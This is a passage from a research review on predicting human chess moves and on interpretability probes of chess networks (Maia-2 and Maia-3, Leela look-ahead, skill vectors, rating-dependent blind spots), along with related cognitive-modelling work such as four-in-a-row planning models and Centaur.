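*Matilda* keeps the search separate from the predictor. Maia-3 supplies its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish scores each one, and a small additional network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. To isolate the effect of the engine scores, *Matilda* compares two versions of the additional network that are identical except that only one receives the scores. The scores reduced the logarithmic penalty by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. The largest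 reduction, 41 percent, came where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical refutation and the player avoided that move. In a parallel experiment in Go, the gain was about 2 percent for professionals and almost zero for strong amateurs. The data for chess players rated below 2500 included no engine scores, so *Matilda* does not show whether search would help predict their moves.

An engine score reflects facts about the board, such as whether a move loses the queen. It predicts a grandmaster's choice well because the grandmaster has usually worked out the same facts. To predict the choice of a player rated 1100, a forecaster would also need to know whether the player has worked them out, which the score doesn't measure.

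### Adding the clock

Most test sets leave out positions where a player is short of time, and so does Maia-3's training data. Dziwniel and Lu included these positions and added the time control, the clocks and recent move times to the inputs of the Maia-3 design. They compared their largest network with the released Maia-3 on 1.49 million positions from May 2026, taken from bullet (very fast), blitz and rapid (slower) games. Their network was 1.34 percentage points more accurate overall (56.79 percent against 55.45) and 4.92 points more accurate where the player had less than 5 percent of the starting time left.

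Some of that lead comes from the choice of test, since Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, without positions from time trouble. On blitz positions filtered as Maia-3's developers filter them, the lead was 0.42 points. To measure how much depended on the time inputs, Dziwniel and Lu gave each position the clock readings and recent move times of another position with the same time control. This removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points in severe time trouble. The network clearly relies on the clock, but shuffling the inputs probably overstates how much the clock adds, because a wrong reading can hurt predictions more than a missing one.

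A fairer estimate comes from two smaller networks that Dziwniel and Lu trained on the same data for the same number of steps, one with the time inputs and one without.

| Share of starting time left | With time inputs | Without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Below 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |

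The overall difference was 0.73 points. Three shorter training runs of each network gave a similar pattern. The benefit was somewhat larger for stronger players, who may respond to the clock more systematically.

Accuracy understates how much the clock helps, because the clock has its biggest effect on how many mistakes the network predicts. People's moves lost an average of 0.60 pawns compared with the engine's best move when they had plenty of time, and 1.36 pawns in severe time trouble. Moves drawn at random from the time-aware network's probabilities lost almost exactly as much as the human moves. Moves drawn from the network without clock information lost about 0.15 pawns too little in severe time trouble and too much when there was plenty of time, as one would expect if it had learned a single average.

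Dziwniel and Lu then kept the boards fixed and changed only the clock. In positions where people were in severe time trouble, they blundered 11.6 percent of the time. The time-aware network blundered in 11.4 percent of them with the true clock readings and 9.0 percent with readings that showed comfortable time. The network without time inputs blundered in 9.5 percent.

In some ways, the clock reading acts as a stand-in for a mental state. Players who are short of time feel hurried and look at fewer possibilities, and the time inputs improved predictions of thinking time and resignation as well as moves. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The network with the time inputs predicted 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the network without them.

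But the network can do all of this without a variable for being hurried. The records contain very many games at every stage of the clock, so it can learn directly that people blunder more when time is short. The clock reading is also the same for a calm player and a panicking one, and it doesn't show which threat either has missed. Recent move times give a little more information about the individual, but they are also observable facts about behaviour.

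The 9.0 percent figure is also hard to check because it is a prediction of how these players would have done with more time than they had. Players who run short of time may be slower or less sure of themselves in general, so time pressure may not explain all of the difference between 11.4 and 9.0 percent. Establishing its effect would require giving people the same positions with randomly chosen time limits.

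### Predicting one person

Thousands of players can share the same rating. To model individual players, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) continued training a Maia network on a single player's games. This raised accuracy for that player by more than 4 points on average and improved prediction of both good moves and serious blunders. According to *Matilda*, the method needs at least about 5,000 games, and with 1,000 the ordinary Maia network is often better.

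The personal networks can also identify people. Given one player's moves from 100 games, they picked out the right person from 400 candidates 98 percent of the time, although nobody had trained them to do so. They could also do it from the player's mistakes alone, or from the later parts of games, where most positions are new. So people's errors differ in pattern as well as frequency, and a network can learn each person's pattern.

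Later methods need far fewer games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) describes one called Maia4All, which first learns a list of numbers for each player in a pool of "prototype" players with about 2,500 games each. It then matches a new player to the prototypes and adjusts the resulting list, using as few as 20 of the new player's games. *Matilda* represents each player with 32 numbers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For players the network had never seen, this began to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. It reduced the logarithmic penalty for club players by only about 1 percent, and the weakest of them benefited most. A probe could recover little of a player's rating from the 32 numbers, so they mostly capture something other than strength.

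How well a model captures a player depends on the measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, which raised average move-prediction accuracy from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. Adding a tree search then cut accuracy to 26.3 percent but improved the results on their own measure of style, which represents each move as a point and compares the distribution of the model's points with that of the player's. The distance between the two distributions fell from 0.141 to 0.101, compared with about 0.046 between two samples of the same player's games. However, a model could do well on this measure by playing the right kinds of move in the wrong positions, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search may just have smoothed out the distribution.

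Like a rating, a personal model describes a trait. It might encode that a player often overlooks knight checks, which would be useful to a coach or an opponent, without representing whether that player has missed the fork on f3 today.

### Models that state a thought process

Psychologists predict moves differently, by writing down a theory of how people think and fitting it to their choices. Bas van Opheusden, Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Chess is too complicated for the purpose, so they used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are easy to learn, but good play requires looking several moves ahead.

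Their model chooses a move in stages:

- It ignores some patterns on the board, chosen at random, to represent lapses of attention.
- It scores positions by counting the remaining patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row, for each side. It adds some random error to the score.
- It looks ahead along the most promising line, discards moves that seem much worse than the best one, and has a fixed chance of stopping after each step.
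- It plays the move that looks best, or occasionally a random one.

The model has about ten adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to each player's moves. One is the probability of ignoring a pattern, and others determine how far ahead the model searches.

This model has a variable for a fact the player has overlooked, which the blind-spot account requires. It also separates two kinds of oversight. A player may fail to block three in a row because they didn't notice the pattern, or because they stopped searching before reaching the losing move. Pointing at the board should help with the first kind, and more thinking time should help with the second. But the model draws a new set of ignored patterns on every turn, so it cannot represent a player who keeps missing the same threat, and it would not lower its forecast after White ignored a fork once.

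Van Opheusden and colleagues used the fitted model to predict response times and eye movements as well as choices, and ran a Turing test in which observers tried to tell the model's games from human ones. They found that stronger players plan further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. Experts were also better at remembering and reconstructing board patterns. Dziwniel and Lu's chess records can't replace experiments that impose time limits, such as the one in an earlier paper from van Opheusden's group, *A computational model for decision tree search* (2017), which concluded that people search less under time pressure.

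Planning depth in these studies is still inferred, and the estimate depends on the model. A player who recognises winning patterns at a glance might look like one who calculates further. The eye movements and response times reduce this concern because the theory's predictions about them could have been wrong, and a theory about choices alone would not have predicted them at all.

Networks can help improve such theories. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023), Kuperwajs, Heiko Schütt and Wei Ji Ma trained networks on 10,874,547 games of four in a row. It is normally hard to tell whether a theory's wrong predictions come from a fault in the theory or from randomness in people. If a network predicts the same moves well, there must be a pattern that the theory has missed. The researchers examined positions where the best network did much better than their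 planning model, worked out for themselves what the model was missing, and added three extensions, ranging from a simple preference in the opening to changes in how the model plans near the end of the game.

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) predicts moves without large networks. It codes textbook opening advice, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and reports accuracies above 80 percent where Maia scored 47 to 53 percent. These figures are for different tasks. The paper's classifiers decide whether the person played one particular move, with played and unplayed moves balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time, whereas Maia has to pick one move out of twenty or thirty. When the paper's models estimated how likely each move was, they could not match Maia.

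### Beliefs about the other player

In four in a row, the model's hidden variables concern the board. Economists have long studied simpler games in which the important variable is what one player expects the other to do. In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. Here is an invented example:

| | Other picks Left | Other picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| You pick Up | you get 8, other gets 2 | you get 1, other gets 6 |
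| You pick Down | you get 3, other gets 3 | you get 5, other gets 4 |

A "level-1" player assumes that the other person picks at random. Up is then worth 4.5 on average and Down is worth 4, so Up looks better. A "level-2" player thinks about the other person's payoffs, notices that Right always pays them more, and picks Down. To allow for mistakes, theorists usually make the better option more likely without making it certain:

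$$P(\text{Up})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(U_{\text{Up}}-U_{\text{Down}})}}$$

$U$ is the expected payoff, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. With $\lambda=0.5$, a level-1 player picks Up 56 percent of the time and a level-2 player 12 percent of the time. A population split evenly between the two picks Up 34 percent of the time.

A population of only level-2 players who make more errors, with $\lambda$ at about 0.165, also picks Up 34 percent of the time. So this game can't show whether people fail to think about each other or just make mistakes. Suppose the experimenter swaps the other person's payoffs for Left and Right and leaves yours alone. Level-1 players ignore the change, while level-2 players now expect Left. The mixed population should pick Up 74 percent of the time and the error-prone one 70 percent. A few thousand choices would be enough to tell the two populations apart,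 though using many different games would work better. Because your own payoffs haven't changed, a change in your choice suggests you thought about the other person, unless you also care how much they win.

For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. They then modified the network so that it had to base its predictions on how well people respond to what they expect the other player to do and how far they reason about that player, both of which could vary from game to game. Both turned out to depend on how complicated the game is, and this dependence helped explain how long people took to decide.

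The first network had no built-in variable for expectations, yet it predicted moves better than theories that had one. Predictive success is therefore a poor guide to whether a model contains such a variable. The result does not show that people lack expectations, since the second model explained much of the first network's advantage by describing expectations more flexibly.

### The dispute over Centaur

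The same issue came up on a much larger scale in 2025, when *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues, introduced Centaur. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. It predicted new participants' behaviour better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or moved to a new subject area. After the extra training, its internal activations predicted people's brain activity better. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

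Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that predicting choices is different from modelling the process behind them. They reported that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. This is a fair test of whether Centaur has learned a general limit on human memory, and Centaur failed it. It may still have learned more specific things about the tasks in its training data.

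Two other criticisms concern how researchers measure Centaur's success. Centaur normally receives a person's real earlier choices when it predicts their next one. In *Not yet AlphaFold for the mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had it produce whole sequences of choices by itself, and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always answer with the letter J. Centaur's predictions of the original human choices got worse, but in some tasks they were still better than those of the psychological models. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the choices rather than on understanding the task.

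Centaur's success with altered tasks is the best evidence that it models cognition, because a table of past choices could not achieve it, although a flexible model of choices could. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur as Kuperwajs and colleagues used their networks, to find responses that a simple theory failed to predict and then improve the theory. This use doesn't depend on whether Centaur itself models cognition.

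### What a high score rules out

The scores rule out some simple ideas about chess players. Networks predict human mistakes from the position, the rating and the clock, so those mistakes can't be mostly random. Weakened engines predict weak players badly, which suggests that weak players aren't just strong players with some errors mixed in. A predictor that does well at each rating, and blunders more when the clock runs down, must be sensitive to what makes people go wrong.

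Neither a high nor a low move-prediction score shows whether a network represents what a player has overlooked. A network without a variable for this can be just as accurate as one that has it. The four-in-a-row model has a variable for patterns the player has overlooked, but it predicts moves less accurately than a network that was not designed to have one.

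## Player skill and future moves found inside chess networks

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) gave the first evidence that a network trained on human games can infer something about the players that is not in its input. Karvonen trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next character in each game's text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models received no board, rules or ratings. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, still produced legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not just copying memorized games.

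### Reading a rating from the activations

The network needs some record of where the pieces are in order to produce legal moves. Karvonen trained a probe for each square, and the probes identified its contents correctly 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for a network with random weights. He then removed a piece, such as a white pawn on c2, from this internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for it, without changing the text of the game. This raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 41 to 92 percent.

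Lichess records the players' ratings, so Karvonen could also train a probe for White's strength. The activations at each layer are a list of 512 numbers, $A$. The probe multiplies them by a table of learned weights, $W$, to get one score for "low" and one for "high", and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P=\text{softmax}(A\,W)$$

Karvonen first used a probe to predict White's rating from positions between turns 25 and 35, because the opening reveals little about skill. The average error was 150 points, but even a probe on a network with random weights was off by just 215. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is rarely far wrong. He therefore had the probe classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, leaving out players in between. It was right 90.5 percent of the time for the larger network and 88.6 percent for the smaller one.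 With random weights, the figures were 69.3 and 70.2 percent.

A network with random weights still produces different activations for different games, and a probe can learn some information from them. The 21-point gap is therefore a better measure of what training added than the 90.5 percent alone.

A network could infer a player's skill from their moves. Suppose that players below 1550 make a pointless move one time in five, and players above 2050 one time in twenty. Each pointless move then multiplies the odds of a low rating over a high one by four, and five of them multiply the odds by about a thousand. Each sensible move lowers the odds slightly. A network that tracks some version of these odds can predict the rest of the game better.

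### The skill vector

Karvonen also tested whether the network uses this estimate of skill. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, and took the difference. He then added this "skill vector" to the activations at several layers while the network played:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,(\bar{x}_{\text{high}}-\bar{x}_{\text{low}})$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, with negative values subtracting the vector. If the change is too large, the network outputs random characters, so Karvonen kept it small enough that at least 98 percent of moves stayed legal. A vector made from the probe's weights also worked, though slightly less well.

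The opponent was Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
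| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random opening moves cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6 to 16.7 percent. Karvonen suspected that the network was predicting weak play, because a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players, and a good predictor should continue it with weak moves. The drop could also mean that the network had learned only superficial patterns, which fail in strange positions. The rating probe supported the first explanation, classing 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost performance. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post on the same experiments, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the other half is missing because the method is crude or because the network struggles with such positions.

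The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because almost any disturbance will make a chess network play worse, but few will more than double its win rate. In normal games the increase was small, probably because the players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, already above the network's own strength.

### What the network infers about the players

The network infers the players' skill from their moves and uses it to choose the next move. A prediction score could not show this. Skill is a latent variable that concerns the players rather than the board. Maia-2 and Maia-3 instead receive ratings as an input.

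But skill is a trait, so inferring a player's skill is not yet attributing a mental state. The skill vector doesn't represent any particular threat, such as the fork on f3. When Karvonen added it at every character of the game, the model played better throughout.

The network's estimate of skill may not describe an individual player. Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength, so a probe trained to predict White's rating could be detecting the level of the whole game. Games between a strong player and a weak one could test this by showing whether the estimate changes depending on whose turn it is.

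The experiment also measured how often the network won, not how well it predicted people's moves. If the vector represents the players' skill, adding it should improve predictions of strong players' moves and worsen predictions of weak players' moves. The win rates are consistent with this, but they establish only that the vector changes the network's own play. The network itself played White in those games, so there was no person whose beliefs it could have represented, rightly or wrongly.

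### Looking ahead in Leela

A plan is closer to a mental state than a rating is, because it concerns particular moves in a particular game. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for plans in Leela Chess Zero. They switched off its tree search and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network plays at a Lichess rating above 2600 with a single pass through its layers per move. It might rely only on patterns in the current position, or it might also represent its own future moves.

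The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. The knight move makes sense only because White can then give checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change one square's activations at a time. Jenner and colleagues did this with a method called activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as a missing piece, that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If this lowered the probability Leela gave the winning move, the replaced activations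 held information that Leela's output depends on.

In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. In each puzzle, 61 squares remain after excluding this one, the square that differed in the corrupted copy, and the winning move's landing square. Patching the most important of those 61 lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

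Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the immediate move. One number in this head controls the flow between those two squares, and the network has about 1.5 million such numbers in total. When they set that one number to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect.

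Other heads follow the movement of one type of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network compute what the rook would do on its new square. To test this, the researchers used puzzles where the winning line continues beyond the follow-up, and blocked information leaving the moved piece's new square through the heads for that type of piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

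Finally, they trained a probe to name the landing square of the follow-up. It gives every square $y$ a score based on the activations $h$ of that square and of the square $t$ where the immediate move lands:

$$\text{score}(y)=(U h_y)\cdot(V h_t)+c$$

$U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

A network with random weights is a weak baseline, because someone who knows the board and the winning move can often guess what follows. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used a harder one in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They trained an image-generating network to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard, then probed its activations for later moves. For comparison, they gave the same kind of probe a full description of the board and the correct move. On a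 measure of how highly the probe ranks the right squares, the activations scored 47.1 percent for the player's follow-up and the baseline scored 41.4, a real but modest difference. These figures do not carry over to Leela, which is a different network, but part of Leela's lead over random weights probably also comes from follow-ups that can be guessed from the board and the best move. The patching results are stronger evidence than that lead.

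### How far the look-ahead goes

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles with one clear solution, so they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner says that some of the puzzles showed no effect. He adds that the experiments cannot show whether the network starts from an attractive checkmate and works back to the move that prepares it, or starts from possible moves and evaluates what follows each.

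*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. The fifth move, counting each side's moves separately, often affected Leela's choice, and the seventh seemed to be near the limit of its look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to test whether Leela considers more than one line of play. Corrupting the squares that one line depends on often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it represented both.

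A network may compute a correct plan and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela would have made at each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, and a probe could read the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles Leela solved. The last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. Steering in random directions helped far less.

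Leela's network can contain the winning move and still output a different one, even though it does not predict human moves. So if a human-move predictor contained the winning move and still predicted that the player would miss it, this alone would not show that the network represents the player's oversight.

The strongest evidence of planning comes from another game, Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a small maze onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues used probe directions to insert a plan they had chosen into a network that had learned to play Sokoban. The network then formed and carried out that plan. Depending on the layer, this worked 90 to 99 percent of the time for plans about where to walk and 56 to 81 percent for plans about where to push a box. With directions from randomly initialised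 probes, it worked at most about a third of the time. Jenner told Filan that his group had no comparable result for Leela. The group could make Leela ignore its best move, but had not made it adopt a different plan.

### The opponent's reply

Patching gives little sign that these networks represent the opponent's choices, even though a plan in chess has to allow for them. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than the square of the follow-up. Cruz found the same for longer puzzles. Whenever the reply landed on a different square from the other moves, that square had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice, although probes could read some information about the reply.

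This may be partly because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where the reply is usually obvious. In any case, that reply is the best one available. Leela learned from games it played against itself, so if it does predict a reply, it predicts what a very strong player would do, not what a particular person is likely to overlook.

A second version of Razlighi and colleagues' network draws a short video of the moves to come, including the opponent's, so the researchers could look at predicted replies directly. After a correct first move, the drawn reply was the opponent's best in 51.4 percent of puzzles. After a mistake, it was the best in only 28.6 percent, and it left the network's side with a winning probability 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. The researchers call this tendency to draw cooperative replies after a mistake "wishful thinking".

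They then fixed the video frames of the opponent's reply to show either a refutation of the network's move or a weak reply. Whichever reply was shown, the network changed its move in only 0.8 percent of 1,000 puzzles. Training on whole lines of play had made its first moves more accurate (41.7 percent, against 33.7 percent for a network trained on the first move alone), but its choice of move hardly depended on the reply it drew. A network can therefore explicitly forecast another player's move and make almost no use of the forecast.

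### Whose plan is it?

The plan in Leela is the network's own, in the sense that the later moves it represents help determine the move it outputs. This doesn't mean that Leela has intentions. Its training rewarded finding good moves, so a probe for White's follow-up finds a move that is good for White. If a player rated 1100 has the knight puzzle on their board and doesn't know there is a checkmate, Leela's activations will still contain the rook move to h4, just as they would if a grandmaster had planned it.

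A human-move predictor forecasts what somebody else will do, so a later move represented inside it could in principle be part of that person's plan. But if a probe found the rook move to h4 in Maia-3, there would also be less interesting explanations. The network might represent the checkmate only as a fact about the board, or it might have learned that people who put the knight on g6 usually move the rook to h4 next, which is action prediction extended by two moves.

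Bad plans would make a better test because they differ from the best line. In the missed fork, White moves the queen to d2, perhaps intending to bring a rook to d1. An alert opponent would give the knight check on f3 before White could move the rook. A network that represents only good moves need not represent the rook move here, and one that predicts the actual sequence of moves should give it a low probability. A network that attributes a plan to White might still represent it, because the plan explains the queen move.

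The variable should also depend on the player, not just the position. Two players with the same rating can reach the same position by different routes, and their earlier moves may suggest different plans. If the probe decodes the same plan in both games, it is probably detecting something about the board. Maia-3 could pass this test because its input includes seven earlier positions. Jenner and colleagues adapted Leela to use only the current board, so the version they studied could not pass.

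Maia-3 might represent a plan inferred from the history without using it to predict moves, so the last step would be an intervention like the one in Sokoban. Researchers would replace one plan with another and check that the predicted move changes to match, while the probe outputs for the board, including the fork, stay the same. Because Maia-3 computes each forecast from scratch, they would have to insert the new plan again on White's next turn and check whether the new forecast still fits it.

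### Has anyone tested a human-move predictor?

Nobody appears to have published such a test by December 2026. The closest work is Litman's on Maia-3. As the rating input rises from 700 to 2500, the attention heads that matter most for a knight fork lie deeper in the network, by 0.88 of a layer on average. For forks by other pieces, the shift is a little over half a layer. For checkmates, the shift is about the same whether the mate takes one, two or three moves. Litman points out that stronger human players also plan further ahead, but if the deeper heads were computing moves further ahead, the shift should be larger for longer sequences. He measured the score of the immediate move and did not look for the player's later moves.

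His earlier posts also show how easy it is to mislabel part of a network. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1*, which tested only a rating of 2700, found a layer where the score for a knight fork suddenly rises and identified one head that seemed to be involved. After further tests, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* concluded that this supposed "fork detector" mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Someone who found a "plan" in Maia-3 would need to rule out similar alternative explanations. The features that Monroe and colleagues found in Maia-3, such as forks and pins, represent facts about the board.

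Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, studied another network trained on the text of human games. Its predictions had largely settled by the ninth of its twelve layers. The researchers could not determine what the last five layers do. They suggest these layers may be involved in long-term strategy but did not test this.

In practice, researchers can also use the moves players went on to make as labels for a probe, but a plan that the opponent prevented leaves no clear trace in the game record. To find out whether a network had represented such a plan correctly, researchers would have to ask the players during the game what they intended to do next.

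## Blind spots in networks that imitate weaker players

A low rating might make Maia-2 predict more blunders because the network loses information about the position, such as the fact that a rook is under attack. Or the network might keep this information but let it influence the predicted move less. Jiao and colleagues call these hypotheses "skill-dependent knowledge encoding" and "skill-dependent knowledge externalization", and *Playing Dumb* tests them against each other. The result bears on the blind-spot account because a network that no longer encodes a threat can hardly represent that a player has missed it.

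Researchers who use language models as simulated students face a similar problem. A model that is good at algebra might have to answer like a child who isn't, so that a trainee teacher can practise on it. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the "competence paradox". They argue that a language model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so it may reason like an expert and then add a superficial error. They want developers to specify what the simulated student can access at each moment, what causes its errors, and whether teaching changes either. This is hard to check in ordinary language but easier in chess, where ratings measure skill and a simple program can check which facts are true of a position.

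### How the rating enters Maia-2

Maia-2 first uses a convolutional network, which doesn't receive the ratings, to turn the board into eight lists of 1,024 numbers. Two attention blocks then combine information from these lists. Tang and colleagues gave each of 11 rating bands its own learned list of 128 numbers, which shifts the attention "queries" and so changes what information each of the eight lists takes from the others. A final layer, the same for every rating, turns the result into a score for each move.

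The rating therefore cannot affect the first stage. If a low rating makes Maia-2 lose information about the board, the loss must happen in the two attention blocks.

### A million blunders that depend on the rating

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on a large collection of Lichess positions at all 11 rating bands, with both players in the same band. They kept the 2.28 million positions where the network's top move is wrong at low ratings, switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and remains the best move at every rating above that. From these, they kept the 1,147,280 where the move predicted at the lowest rating reduces the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. These positions are atypical of chess, since Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 switches cleanly from a wrong move to the best one in only about 22 percent of positions.

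To describe each position, the researchers defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check without looking ahead. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether White has a piece on c4 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, danger to the king, and whether a player can capture the queen. In 93.6 percent of the positions, the high-rating move deals with at least one concept that the low-rating move does not. Dealing with a threatened piece, for instance, means moving or defending it.

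### Reading the concepts at every rating

The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, each rating band and each of the two attention blocks. Every probe had equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 96.0 percent after the first block and 95.9 percent after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across rating bands.

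This could still hide a difference if the network stored the concepts in one form at low ratings and another at high ratings, and each probe adapted to the form at its own rating. So the researchers also tested probes trained at one rating on activations from the others. Average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. In the most extreme case, from the highest rating to the lowest, it was still about 93 percent. The activations change a little with the rating, but the concepts stay readable in nearly the same way.

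These results are good evidence against a loss of the measured concepts, but they are less surprising given how Maia-2 works. Its attention blocks add to the numbers they receive rather than replacing them, so facts about the board computed in the first stage can pass straight through. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to list the legal moves in each position, a side task that applies at every rating. A network that can do this has most of what it needs to tell whether a player can capture the queen.

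The concepts also leave out dangers like the missed knight fork, because they define a fork as a knight already attacking both pieces. When White considers moving the queen to d2, the black knight is still on e5, so there is no fork for a probe to detect. *Playing Dumb* covers simpler oversights, though, such as leaving a rook where a bishop already attacks it. Jiao and colleagues say that plans and threats lasting several moves would need other measures.

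Earlier probes of Maia-2 suggest that the result may not extend to everything the network computes. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and its scores for White's pieces. When applied after the attention blocks, these probes did better at high ratings than at low ones. The performance of probes for simpler facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, hardly changed with rating.

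At low ratings, Maia-2 keeps simple facts about the position, but an overall judgement of it becomes harder to read. This might be because weak players judge positions badly, or because Maia-2 predicts the result of the game and an advantage predicts the result less reliably when both players often blunder. Neither study measured whether a fork that is one move away behaves like the simple facts or like the overall judgement.

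### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the low-rating activations contain enough information to choose a better move. They froze every layer except the last, which holds 8.2 percent of the network's parameters. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a new version of this layer to output the best move at every rating. At a rating of 1100, the new layer therefore received the same activations as the old one.

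On positions held back from training, the new layers found the best move 82.8 percent of the time at ratings below 1200, compared with 14.4 percent for the original. The table also gives results for steering, the second intervention.

| Rating input | Original Maia-2 | Steering with random features | Steering with concept features | New final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
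| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 14.4 percent is low partly because the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 always gets wrong in the lower of the two rating bands that make up the group below 1200. The improvement is still large. At ratings where the original network would have chosen a wrong move, the share of moves that failed to deal with the concept fell from 93.7 to 4.1 percent, and the share of blunders fell from 52.5 to 8.0 percent.

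To check whether the new layers had just learned to correct the particular low-rating activations they trained on, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activations from the highest rating, where the original network already finds the best move. These layers still reached 80.0 percent at ratings below 1200. Since a way of choosing moves learned entirely from high-rating activations works almost as well on low-rating ones, the two kinds of activations must have a lot in common.

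Each new layer had learned something specific to its concept, rather than becoming better at chess in general. When the researchers tried each layer on positions for the other concepts, the improvement largely disappeared. From 1200 upwards, these mismatched layers did worse on average than the original network.

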